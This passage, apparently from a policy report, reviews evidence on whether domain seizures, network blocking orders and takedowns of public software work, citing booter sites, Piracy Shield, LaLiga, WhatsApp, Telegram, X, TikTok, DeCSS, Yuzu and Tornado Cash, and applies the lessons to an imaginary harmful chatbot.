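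None of these orders removed the collection. Daniel Himmelstein and colleagues calculated that in March 2017 Sci-Hub held about 69% of all scholarly articles, and 85% of those in journals that charge readers. Elbakyan was outside the reach of US courts, and she charged nothing, so there were no subscriptions to cut off. Users needed only the site's current address, which they could easily get from a search engine or a colleague.

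Sci-Hub largely stopped uploading new papers after publishers sued in Delhi in December 2020, because its side promised the court not to add any while the case continued. Elbakyan hoped to win in India, so she had a reason to cooperate that she never had in New York.

### Attack-for-hire websites

The best measurements of domain seizures concern booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until its connection fails. A month's subscription costs about $10 to $20, and many customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. These sites are probably the closest match to a paid AI tool built for harm, because they sell a technical ability to people who lack it and some resell capacity from larger sites.

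In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted attacks using decoy machines that imitate the vulnerable servers booters misuse. They estimated the expected number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the season, then looked for weeks with far fewer. They also collected the attack totals that booters publish to attract customers.

In April 2018, police took down Webstresser, a large booter, and arrested its alleged administrators. Attacks worldwide fell by about 21%, but the drop began two weeks later and lasted only three weeks. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

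Broader action had longer-lasting effects. After the FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests in December 2018, attacks were about 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. An earlier drop of about 30% lasted 13 weeks. It began in October 2016, when HackForums, a popular hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. The forum's owner did this after a phone call from an FBI agent, without a court order. Closing the place where customers found and compared booters was apparently as effective as taking down the booters themselves.

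The 2018 seizures also removed two of the three largest booters, which had the side effect of leaving the third with about 60% of the market.

The next large operation came in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) had unusually good data for *Assessing the Aftermath* because they hosted the page to which police redirected the seized domains and could log every visit.

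| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters affected | 48 | 11, nine of them for a second time |
| Domains registered with US companies | 88% | 69% |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks | 20–40%, for up to about six weeks | No clear effect |

Most of the booters that returned used nearly the same names, often changing only the domain ending. Even so, the new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Operators announced them on Telegram, a messaging app, but many customers did not see the news or did not trust it. Some didn't notice the seizure. One customer, whom Vu and colleagues think was probably a reseller, had software that kept sending hundreds of attack orders a day to an address that no longer worked.

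Attacks recovered although visits to the seized booters did not, so the missing customers had either found new booters or turned to other methods. Measuring only traffic to the closed sites would therefore have overstated the operation's success. The two booters that reported more than half of all attacks survived both waves.

Even the six-week fall may overstate the effect, because attacks often drop around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also showed a significant fall in late 2021, when there were no seizures. The same doubt applies to the 2018 operation, although Collier and colleagues allowed for normal seasonal changes.

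### Why some effects lasted longer

The May 2023 seizures had less effect partly because the least committed operators had already gone. After the December 2022 seizures, when police also arrested seven people, 23 of the 48 booters never returned, and one operator told customers that the income was no longer worth the risk. Repeating a seizure also gives the remaining operators practice. The typical booter took eight hours to get a newly bought address working in December and two hours in May.

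Arresting an operator stops them from reopening the next day, which seizing a domain name cannot do. Publicity around court cases is a less reliable deterrent. Collier and colleagues found no consistent fall in attacks after sentencings, and the sociologist Isak Ladegaard found that sales on a drug market rose after heavily reported ones.

Loss of trust works differently because it affects people whom police never find. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and later revealed that it was behind them. Earlier, from December 2017 to June 2018, it had bought search adverts telling people in Britain that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. During those months, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets kept rising. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, but the adverts cost a few thousand pounds and required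 no seizures.

Payment was another weak point. When PayPal closed accounts linked to a booter called vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. The closures shrank the business, but the site stayed open and was probably still profitable.

If police seized the domain of Marlow, the imaginary chatbot, but not its servers, a determined operator could probably restore it in a day or two, though it would probably lose most of its casual visitors. Seizing the servers would hurt Marlow more than it would hurt a booter, which can run on cheap rented machines.

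## What happened when courts ordered networks to block apps and websites?

Blocking orders against piracy sites pushed some viewers towards paid services, but only when a court blocked many sites at once. Blocks on large apps were less successful. Higher courts lifted Brazil's blocks on WhatsApp within hours or days, and Russia tried for two years to block Telegram and failed. But Brazil's 2024 block on X held for 39 days, until X had met the court's demands.

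### How a provider blocks a site

A provider can block a site by its name, by its numerical address or by inspecting each connection. Blocking by name is the simplest, since the provider only has to change an entry in its own directory, but that entry often serves more than a website, such as email. In 2002 a German regional authority, acting without a court, ordered providers to block neo-Nazi sites hosted abroad. *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content* reports tests of 27 providers. Twelve still let customers reach one of the sites, Stormfront, if they left out the "www", and all 27 blocked at least some email. Only 55% had complied, even on the most generous reading of the order.

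Blocking a site's IP address is harder for its operator to get around, because a new name won't help if it leads to the same address. It also does the most damage to other sites. Companies such as Cloudflare, which resisted the Grooveshark order, put their own servers between visitors and their customers' websites, so thousands of unrelated sites can share a few addresses. An internet provider that blocks one of these addresses blocks every site that uses it, because the browser sends the site's name only after connecting.

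Most addresses carry far fewer sites. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) reports that almost half of the addresses on several security block lists led to a single site, and fewer than 10% led to more than 100. But those lists cover things like machines that attack others, while a pirate streamer has a good reason to choose a crowded address.

Providers can block more selectively by inspecting the connection. Web traffic is usually encrypted, but the browser often sends the site's name in readable form as it opens the connection, so the provider's equipment can drop only connections to names on its list. Doing this for millions of customers is expensive. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which the equipment runs quick checks on many connections and closely examines only the suspicious ones. A newer standard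 encrypts the name too, which makes this method less reliable.

### Blocking one piracy site or 53

The best evidence on what users do after a block comes from Britain. The High Court ordered the six largest internet providers there to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared the three waves using the browsing records of people who had let a research company monitor their computers.

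Everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people who had visited the blocked sites often with people who had visited them rarely or never. Any effect of the blocks on behaviour should be largest among the most frequent visitors.

After the 2012 block, the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay cut their visits to it from about 231 a month to 12. Their visits to other torrent file-sharing sites rose from 80 to 103. They also visited VPN sites more, though still rarely. Danaher and colleagues found no lasting increase in the use of paid streaming services.

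After the 2014 wave of blocks, visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 88%, and visits to piracy sites that remained open fell too. People who had used the blocked sites visited paid services such as Netflix 7% to 12% more than they otherwise would have, and some appear to have subscribed for the first time. The 2013 wave also increased paid streaming, and it reduced visits to unblocked file-hosting sites but not to unblocked torrent sites.

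Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to find a replacement. Someone who loses one favourite site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens at once has to search for an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk downloading a virus. This explanation fits the closure of kino.to, whose users quickly found other sites, and a Dutch block on The Pirate Bay that produced no lasting fall in piracy.

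However, Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, so people blocked from pirate sites also had a much better lawful alternative by late 2014. Three events in one country are too few to separate the effect of blocking more sites from the effect of growth in paid streaming. The evidence for 2012 and 2013 is also thinner, because the research company released figures for only ten groups of users in each wave. The 2013 rise in paid streaming falls just short of statistical significance under the strictest test.

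The gain was also small compared with the piracy that remained. In the months after the 2014 blocks, the 122 heaviest users each still made about 78 visits a month to piracy sites and three to paid ones.

### Italy's 30-minute blocks

A live match loses most of its value when it ends, so there is no time for a court hearing about each pirate stream. To block streams faster, Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, adopted a platform called Piracy Shield in early 2024. Rights holders enter the IP addresses and domain names of pirate streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither AGCOM nor the providers check the entries first, and no judge reviews them.

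Less than a month after the launch, a rights holder entered a Cloudflare IP address for blocking and cut Italy off from more than 40,000 websites. In October 2024 another listed a domain name that both Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and Italians lost the two services for several hours. The provider blocked by domain name in that case, which is precise only if the domain serves nothing else.

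Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (*90th Minute*, 2025) looked for smaller accidental blocks that never reached the news. AGCOM keeps its list secret, so they worked from a leaked copy and checked its entries on two public websites that look up one address or name at a time. The list had 10,918 addresses and 42,654 names, though providers had since unblocked more than half of the names. Sommese and colleagues then searched for other sites that depended on the blocked entries and opened by hand those that still responded.

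The researchers confirmed that 510 sites unrelated to streaming had been blocked, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Blocking by IP address caused 508 of these cases, and only 131 addresses were responsible, about 1% of those on the list. The real total is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't classify another 804 sites and couldn't see most failures in email or business software.

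Italy's blocks on IP addresses have no end date, and hosting companies reassign old addresses to new customers, so a new customer can inherit a block. A Portuguese hosting company rented an address that Piracy Shield had blocked about three months earlier. It lost email contact with its Italian customers and asked for a new address without ever learning the cause. Affected sites stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. Owners who find out about a block can ask AGCOM to lift it.

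The blocks' effect on piracy is less clear. Of 6,630 blocked domain names that Sommese and colleagues followed, 4,039 later pointed to at least one IP address that wasn't on the blocklist. That suggests evasion, although websites also change addresses for ordinary reasons. A 2024 traffic analysis covered in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* indicates that illegal viewing may have fallen somewhat. But TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite 'Piracy Shield' Blocking Efforts* reports little effect on piracy rates and growing losses for rights holders. Loss estimates are a weak measure of a block's effect because they depend on guesses about what pirates would otherwise have paid.

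### Spain's match-day blocks

In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona ordered internet providers to block addresses linked to pirate football streams during matches. LaLiga, which runs Spain's top football league, had requested the order with the television arm of the telecoms company Telefónica. LaLiga's president reportedly said in 2025 that the league blocks around 3,000 addresses each weekend.

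The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit whose volunteers test which sites they can reach, measured the effects between January and June 2026. Its *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that 554,507 of the 9.2 million website names tested led to a blocked address at least once. Blocking just four to 20 addresses in an hour could disrupt more than 400,000 names. Affected sites included Greenpeace Argentina, the Australian Senate and an Italian court.

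As in Italy, most of the affected names shared a few blocked addresses. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace served 18,592 of them. Amazon's main network accounted for 58% of the blocked addresses but only about 2% of the affected names, while Cloudflare's accounted for 90% of the names.

OONI's total isn't comparable with the 510 Italian sites, because OONI counted names without checking whether anyone used the sites behind them. The Italian figure before hand-checking was 7,114. Even so, Spain's blocks clearly reached many more names. But most Spanish providers lifted the blocks soon after each match, so outages there usually lasted hours, compared with most of a year in Italy. Cloudflare partly sponsored OONI's research, and LaLiga disputes its method.

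Bustos (2026), in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, describes a consultant who had been unable to access his blocked business for 115 hours. In November the blocks even affected the customer-support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet service, according to Van der Sar in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*.

Legal challenges to the blocks have failed so far. In March 2025 the Barcelona court rejected requests to annul its order from Cloudflare and RootedCON, an association that runs a security conference. On 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal, as Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. The court held that the appeal lacked the special constitutional importance that Spanish law requires, and it didn't rule on whether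 the blocks are lawful. RootedCON has mentioned the European Court of Human Rights as a possible next step, and that court's ruling in *Kharitonov* would help RootedCON's case there.

In 2023, the EU's intellectual property office advised blocking IP addresses only during the live event and exempting those known to be shared. Spain has largely followed the advice on timing. If it also exempted shared addresses, nearly all the over-blocking would stop, but pirate streamers would then have a strong incentive to move to those addresses.

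### Orders against companies other than internet providers

Claimants have also begun to seek orders against the VPNs and directory services that let customers get around a block. In February 2026, LaLiga and Telefónica reportedly obtained Spanish orders requiring NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 websites. Both VPN companies said they heard of the case only when the orders became public.

In Italy, AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14 million for refusing to apply Piracy Shield's blocks to its services. An administrative court upheld the fine on 17 July 2026, and Cloudflare said it would appeal, according to Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. The same month, France's highest administrative court upheld a media regulator's order that Cloudflare stop distributing 19 Russia-linked websites in France, according to Telecompaper's *Cloudflare fails in court challenge to Arcom's order against Russian content*.

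A Paris court ordered Cloudflare to prevent access from France to pirate sports streaming sites "by any effective means". Cloudflare stopped carrying the sites for French visitors but left its public directory service unchanged. The broadcaster Canal+ asked for penalties of €50,000 per site per day, but the court refused, relying on Canal+'s own statistics, according to Van der Sar's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France*.

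An order requiring Cloudflare to block a site can be far more precise than blocking an IP address. Cloudflare can see which site each visitor requests, so it can block one customer's site without affecting others at the same address. The drawbacks are that a single company would have to apply a different blocklist for each country and may not get to argue its case before an order takes effect.

### WhatsApp in Brazil

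Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp three times in 2015 and 2016 because the company had not handed over data for criminal investigations. In December 2015 a judge in São Paulo state ordered a 48-hour block. An appeal judge lifted it after about 12 hours, saying it was unreasonable to make millions of people suffer for the company's failure to cooperate. Telegram, a rival app, reported gaining more than a million Brazilian users in that time.

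In March 2016 a judge in the Brazilian state of Sergipe had police arrest a vice-president of Facebook, WhatsApp's owner. Another judge released him the next day. In May the Sergipe judge ordered a 72-hour block of WhatsApp, which an appeal judge lifted after about a day. In July a judge in Rio de Janeiro state blocked the app until WhatsApp complied with a court order, and the president of the Supreme Court lifted that block within hours as disproportionate.

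None of this got the judges the messages they wanted. WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016, which meant that only the sender and recipient could read a message. To comply, it would have had to redesign an app that a billion people used. In 2020 two Supreme Court justices voted that courts could not penalise a company for failing to hand over messages it had no means of reading. A third justice then asked for more time.

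### Telegram in Russia and Spain

Telegram refused to give Russia's security service, the FSB, the keys to its encrypted messages. In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered the app blocked, and the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing the order three days later. Telegram moved its traffic to addresses rented from Amazon and Google. Roskomnadzor then blocked those companies' addresses in bulk, and its list peaked at about 18 million addresses. Online shops, a language school and the messaging app Viber reported failures, while most Telegram users could still get through.

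Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020, citing Telegram's willingness to act against terrorism and extremism, although Telegram never handed over the encryption keys. By then government departments were using Telegram to publish news about the coronavirus. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said the number of Russian users had doubled to at least 30 million during the ban. That is the company's own figure, but nobody seriously claimed the ban had reduced Telegram's audience.

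A 2019 law made Russian internet providers install state-controlled equipment that inspects connections, so Roskomnadzor can now single out one app without blocking millions of addresses. The agency restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025 and began slowing Telegram as a whole in early 2026. In July 2026 the FSB charged Durov in his absence with assisting terrorism. By then authorities in 16 countries had restricted Telegram at some point, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026).

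Some newer restrictions came with a deadline. In June 2026 India's authorities blocked Telegram until the day after a medical entrance exam, which students had to resit because someone had leaked the papers, Firsov (2026) reports in *В Индии заблокировали Telegram*. In November Iraq blocked the app and gave the company 30 days to correct violations, according to Moskva 24's *Мессенджер Telegram заблокировали в Ираке* (2026).

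Telegram's short links, which begin with t.me, stopped working worldwide in July 2026 because of action by the operator of the .me registry in Montenegro, according to CNews' *По всему миру отключен домен Telegram* (2026).

A Spanish judge, Santiago Pedraz, came close to blocking Telegram in March 2024. Television companies had complained that users were sharing their programmes, and Pedraz wanted information that would identify the people behind certain accounts. Telegram was registered in the British Virgin Islands, whose authorities had not answered his request for help. On 22 March he ordered Spanish providers to block the app.

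The judge reversed his order three days later, before the providers had carried it out. After asking the police what a block would do, he concluded that it would be excessive and disproportionate because it would harm millions of people who used Telegram lawfully. He could have asked the police before issuing the order, since the television companies had already waited months for the information and a few more days would have done them little harm.

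### X in Brazil

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court wanted X to remove accounts for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused to remove some of them, incurred fines and closed its Brazilian office. On 30 August 2024, after X missed a deadline to name a legal representative in the country, Moraes ordered a nationwide block of the network, which had more than 20 million users in Brazil.

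Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN or similar means to reach X. He initially told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that part almost at once. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, upheld the block unanimously, although one objected to fining users who weren't parties to the case. The fine was out of proportion to the conduct, since many Brazilians would have needed more than a year to earn what they could owe for a single day.

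Many users moved to other apps. Bluesky, a small rival, gained more than two million users within a week, most of them Brazilian. People use a social network to reach each other, unlike a piracy site, so each group that left made X less useful to those still trying to get on it.

The block failed briefly on 18 September, when X began sending its traffic through Cloudflare. Providers couldn't block the new addresses without cutting off other Cloudflare customers. Brazil's telecoms regulator asked Cloudflare for help, and Cloudflare separated X's traffic so that providers could block only X. X said its return had been inadvertent, and Moraes threatened it with a further fine of 5 million reais a day. Separating traffic in the same way could prevent much of Spain's over-blocking if Cloudflare and LaLiga cooperated.

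Within days X began to comply. It named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid fines of about 28.6 million reais, roughly $5 million. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October.

### TikTok in the United States

Congress, rather than a court, restricted TikTok in the United States, through a law that did not apply to internet providers or users. The law, passed in April 2024, gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business. Unless it sold, app stores could no longer distribute or update the app, and hosting companies could no longer support it. Violators faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who got access, or $850 billion for TikTok's roughly 170 million American users, far more than any one customer was worth to them.

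The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* two days before the deadline. It accepted that the government could act to stop China from collecting data about Americans through the app. TikTok shut off its US service late on 18 January and restored it about 14 hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google returned the app to their stores only in mid-February, after they received a written assurance from the attorney general.

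In the days before the deadline, more than 700,000 people joined RedNote, another Chinese social app. Had the ban lasted, it might have sent users from one Chinese company to another, and Congress would have had to act again to protect the same data.

Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement during 2025, and in January 2026 a joint venture led by American investors took over TikTok's US business. ByteDance kept just under 20%, the most the law allowed. The law changed who controlled TikTok, but a year later than Congress had intended, and the outcome depended on a president who preferred a sale to a ban.

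### When a company gave way

X and ByteDance gave way, while WhatsApp and Telegram did not. The authorities' demands explain this better than market size, since Brazil was one of WhatsApp's largest markets. X could quickly name a representative and block a list of accounts, and ByteDance could sell TikTok's US business. WhatsApp couldn't decrypt its users' messages, and Telegram had built its reputation on refusing to do so.

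A company also has to believe that the block will last. WhatsApp could expect a higher court to lift its block, and each time one did. The Supreme Court itself issued the order against X, so X had nowhere to appeal within Brazil. Telegram could keep its service available despite the block.

Brazil's success is weak evidence that blocking works on its own. Two weeks into the block, Moraes had 18 million reais transferred to the treasury from the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite company that Elon Musk also controls. X may have given in because of the money, the lost users or the threat to Starlink, and the timing fits all three. A company with no assets in Brazil would have faced only the block.

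The measurable effect of court orders against piracy sites in Britain, Italy and Spain was on viewers, and it depended on how many alternatives remained. The orders weren't designed to change the sites' behavior, and the sites had no reputation or lawful business to protect in those countries.

If a court blocked Marlow, the imaginary chatbot, until its maker handed over one user's conversations, the maker could comply the same day, as long as it had kept them. If the court instead demanded that Marlow never again give dangerous advice, the maker would be closer to WhatsApp's position, because no filter could guarantee that. Marlow's users could switch to another chatbot more easily than Brazilians could leave X, because they wouldn't need their friends to switch too.

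## Can software be taken back once copies are public?

Software probably can't be taken back once copies are public, if enough people want it. Courts and government agencies have tried to withdraw a DVD-copying program, files for printing guns, a game emulator and a tool for hiding cryptocurrency payments, and a determined person can still get all four. The orders had more effect on the people involved with the files than on the files' availability, especially on those who sold or kept improving them. Unlike the services in the last three sections, a downloaded file can work without its publisher. Modified copies of LimeWire, for example, ignored its owners' remote settings.

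### DeCSS and its 500 mirrors

Film studios scramble the films on DVDs with a system called CSS so that only players with a licensed key can unscramble them. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online worked out the method by studying a licensed player. Their program, DeCSS, appeared on the internet on 6 October and let anyone with a Windows computer copy a film from the disc.

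The film industry's lawyers sent their first demand letters four weeks later. They wrote to 66 website operators and hosting companies in November, and about 25 of the sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner* (2004). By late December the industry had found the program, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries, and about 93 of those pages were still up.

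In January 2000 eight studios sued in New York under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans supplying tools that break copy protection. Their main target was Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600* and had posted the program DeCSS on its website. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to stop, and Corley took the program down. But he kept a list of links to other sites that offered it and urged readers around the world to post copies. By July the list had nearly 500 entries.

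That August, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2000), Kaplan made the ban permanent and extended it to links. He explained that banning links would matter most for foreign sites, which the studios could not easily sue. He also recognised that a broad rule would make website owners afraid to link to anything, so he required a claimant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and linked to it to spread it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the ban in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

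Corley argued that an order was pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but thought that accepting it would reward defendants for persuading others to copy a file quickly. He compared the situation to a pasture already partly on fire, where a court can still stop someone from lighting another part. A person who didn't yet have DeCSS might get it from Corley's busy website.

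A California appeals court reached the opposite result in a trade secret case. The association that licensed CSS had sued Andrew Bunner and every other site operator it could identify. Programmers responded by handing out diskettes at the courthouse, printing parts of the code on T-shirts and holding contests for new ways to spread it. The trial judge barred the defendants from posting DeCSS, but in 2004 the California Court of Appeal reversed the order against Bunner. The court found that hundreds of sites had posted the program before the association sued, so there was no longer a secret to protect and the order was an unlawful prior restraint.

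Both courts quoted an earlier judge's worry that any internet user could destroy valuable rights by posting them online. They ruled differently because the DMCA bans supplying the tool even if many others do too, while trade-secret law protects information only while it is secret. The California court added that a brief or obscure posting need not destroy a secret. The association might have had a case if it had sued in the first few days.

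DeCSS soon mattered little because other programmers wrote their own unscramblers, including one in the free media player VLC. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003. Companies that sold DVD-copying software fared much worse in US courts. 321 Studios, which had sold about a million copies of its program, closed in 2004 after judges ordered it to stop selling the version that broke CSS. In 2009 Judge Patel, who had handled the Napster case, blocked RealNetworks from selling a similar product. People could still copy DVDs for free, but it became hard to buy a copying program from an established American company.

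### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department, acting without a court order, then told the group to remove the files while it decided whether posting them amounted to exporting arms without a licence. The group obeyed, but other people had already put copies on The Pirate Bay.

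Defense Distributed sued the department in 2015, partly on free-speech grounds, and lost its early requests for an injunction. In June 2018 the government settled anyway, agreeing to let the group publish its files from 1 August and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its legal costs. The group posted some files a few days early. On 30 July eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and the next day Judge Robert Lasnik stopped the settlement from taking effect. Pennsylvania's attorney general said that by then more than 1,000 people had downloaded plans for an AR-15 rifle.

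Lasnik's order, which he extended in August, restored the old export rules and did not apply to people who already had the files. The rules restricted posting the files where foreigners could download them, but allowed Americans to send them to one another by email or post. Wilson promptly began selling them by mail and let buyers choose the price. In response to the argument that the files were already online, Lasnik held that posting them on a well-known site could still cause harm, even if a determined searcher could find a copy elsewhere.

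In November 2019 he struck down the department's decision, partly because it had not adequately explained its change of policy. The government then moved control of the files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online. Another Seattle judge blocked that transfer, but the Ninth Circuit lifted his injunction in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision.

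Nobody has counted the copies of the Liberator files, and newer designs have largely replaced them. In 2020 a different online group released the design for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that needs no regulated factory-made parts. Police have seized examples in several countries, and rebels in Myanmar have used them. The dispute over Defense Distributed's files did little to prevent the spread of this gun, which is far more dangerous than the single-shot Liberator.

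### Yuzu and its successors

Yuzu was an emulator, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another. It let people play Nintendo Switch games on a PC, and it needed copies of Nintendo's secret keys to unscramble the games. Nintendo sued the company behind Yuzu, Tropic Haze, on 26 February 2024, and the two sides announced a settlement a week later.

In *Nintendo of America Inc. v. Tropic Haze LLC* (2024), an agreed order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island required Tropic Haze to pay $2.4 million. It also barred the company and its members from distributing Yuzu, its source code or any similar tool anywhere in the world. They had to hand over the domain name and, if Nintendo asked, delete every copy of Yuzu they controlled. The order also covered outsiders who actively helped them. Yuzu's official downloads disappeared, along with its income from supporters,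 which Nintendo had put at about $30,000 a month.

Yuzu's source code had been public, so thousands of people had copies on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. Nintendo sought to remove these with DMCA notices, which are private demands, not court orders. One notice in May 2024 removed 8,535 repositories, or project folders, according to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo DMCA Notice Wipes Out 8,535 Yuzu Repos, Mig Switch Also Targeted*. GitHub links each copy to the project it came from, and it can remove a whole family of more than 100 copies at once if the complainant alleges that most of them infringe in the same way. In 2025 Nintendo named nine repositories of another emulator, Ryujinx, and GitHub took down 4,238, according to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Easily Kills 4,238 Switch Emu Repos on Yuzu Lawsuit Anniversary* (2025). Ryujinx's creator had already quit after accepting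 an agreement with Nintendo, without being sued.

Nintendo's notices cite the Yuzu judgment to support its claim that distributing such emulators is illegal. Nintendo gives the judgment more weight as a precedent than it deserves, because the two sides asked for it jointly. According to PC Gamer, no dispute over emulators and the DMCA's rules on copy protection had reached trial. But GitHub has little reason to fight Nintendo on behalf of users who pay it nothing.

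The removals have since become smaller. GitHub removed 401 repositories in August 2026, 311 of which contained a Yuzu successor called Suyu, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wipes out 400 more Switch emulator repositories on GitHub*. It removed about 217 in November, some of which held software for a chip that bypasses the console's security, according to Parker's (2026) *Nintendo’s Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects*. The decline may mean that fewer people keep copies, but it is also due to active projects moving elsewhere.

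One of these is Eden, which is based on Yuzu. Its developers had copied their work to their own server before GitHub removed it in February 2026. Android Authority's *Switch emulator Eden is surviving life after Nintendo kicked it off GitHub* (2026) found the source code intact there a few weeks later, although some download links were broken and the developers warned that hosting could become expensive.

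The Escapist (2026) argues that Nintendo made its problem worse, since it once had two main emulators to pursue and now has at least 12. That count comes from a list in a Nintendo notice, which includes Yuzu and Ryujinx themselves and also Skyline, whose developers had stopped work in 2023. Several of the others are close variants of the original two. The emulation newsletter Read Only Memo reported in mid-2025 that most of the projects started right after Yuzu's closure had already disappeared.

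### Tornado Cash, which nobody can switch off

Payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, are public, so anyone can follow money from one address to the next. Tornado Cash hides the link between addresses. A user pays a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraws the same sum to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The programs that run the pools, called smart contracts, are stored on the network. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to alter or delete the contracts.

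On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash without going to court, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. The sanctions barred Americans from any dealings with it and listed its website address and several of its cryptocurrency addresses (Morgan Lewis, 2024). Within days, GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts, and the issuer of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency froze its coins at the listed addresses. Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, and a court convicted him of money laundering in 2024. Tornado Cash's pools kept working throughout. GitHub restored the code in September 2022, after the Treasury said that Americans could lawfully publish it.

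The sanctions reduced use at first. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found a lasting fall in its transactions and in the variety of its users. But deposits reached almost $2 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023. Part of that increase came from the higher price of ether, Ethereum's currency. North Korean hackers had switched to a rival called Sinbad, but after police seized Sinbad in late 2023, they began sending some of their money through Tornado Cash again.

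Lawful users probably had more reason to leave than the hackers did, because they had more to lose from breaking the sanctions. Driving them away can still hinder criminals, because the pool hides each payment among everyone else's and protects criminals less well when honest users leave.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, lost in the trial court and won in the Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the court held that the sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block only "property", and that the service's unchangeable contracts were not property. According to *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, the ruling's central idea is that an owner can keep other people out, but nobody, including the developers, can keep anyone out of Tornado Cash. The judges also observed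 that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from using it.

The law firm BCLP points out that many similar projects keep some control over their software, so the ruling may not protect them. The court also did not decide whether a judge could order a particular person to stop using or promoting the contracts. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

### Is an order against copied files futile?

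A court order is futile if its aim is to remove every copy, since none of the four files came close to disappearing. But that is a weak argument against making an order at all, because a claimant may gain a good deal if fewer people use the file, nobody improves it or nobody can make money from it.

The evidence on casual use is mixed. The best figures come from Tornado Cash, but it was sanctioned, and sanctions threaten users with penalties. The DeCSS and Yuzu orders acted only on the people who supplied the programs. Android Authority's *Nintendo just DMCA'd every Switch emulator (again), but it's not over yet* (2026) predicted that Switch emulators would become harder to find after Nintendo's notices. They did, but nobody has published a count of how many people stopped using them. For DVDs, the order probably made little difference, because free replacements were as easy to use as DeCSS.

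An order can slow development if the software needs regular work. TorrentFreak observed after Yuzu's closure that writing an emulator takes far rarer skills than running a pirate website, which makes it harder for its developers to stay anonymous. New games also keep revealing faults that need fixing. More than a year passed before Yuzu had a successor that looked likely to last, but by January 2026 Eden was improving its handling of *Metroid Prime 4*, a new release, according to Android Authority's *The best Switch emulator now runs Metroid Prime 4* (2026). Nintendo seems to have gained a delay during the last year or so of the original Switch's time as its main console, which may have been worth far more to it than the $2.4 million.

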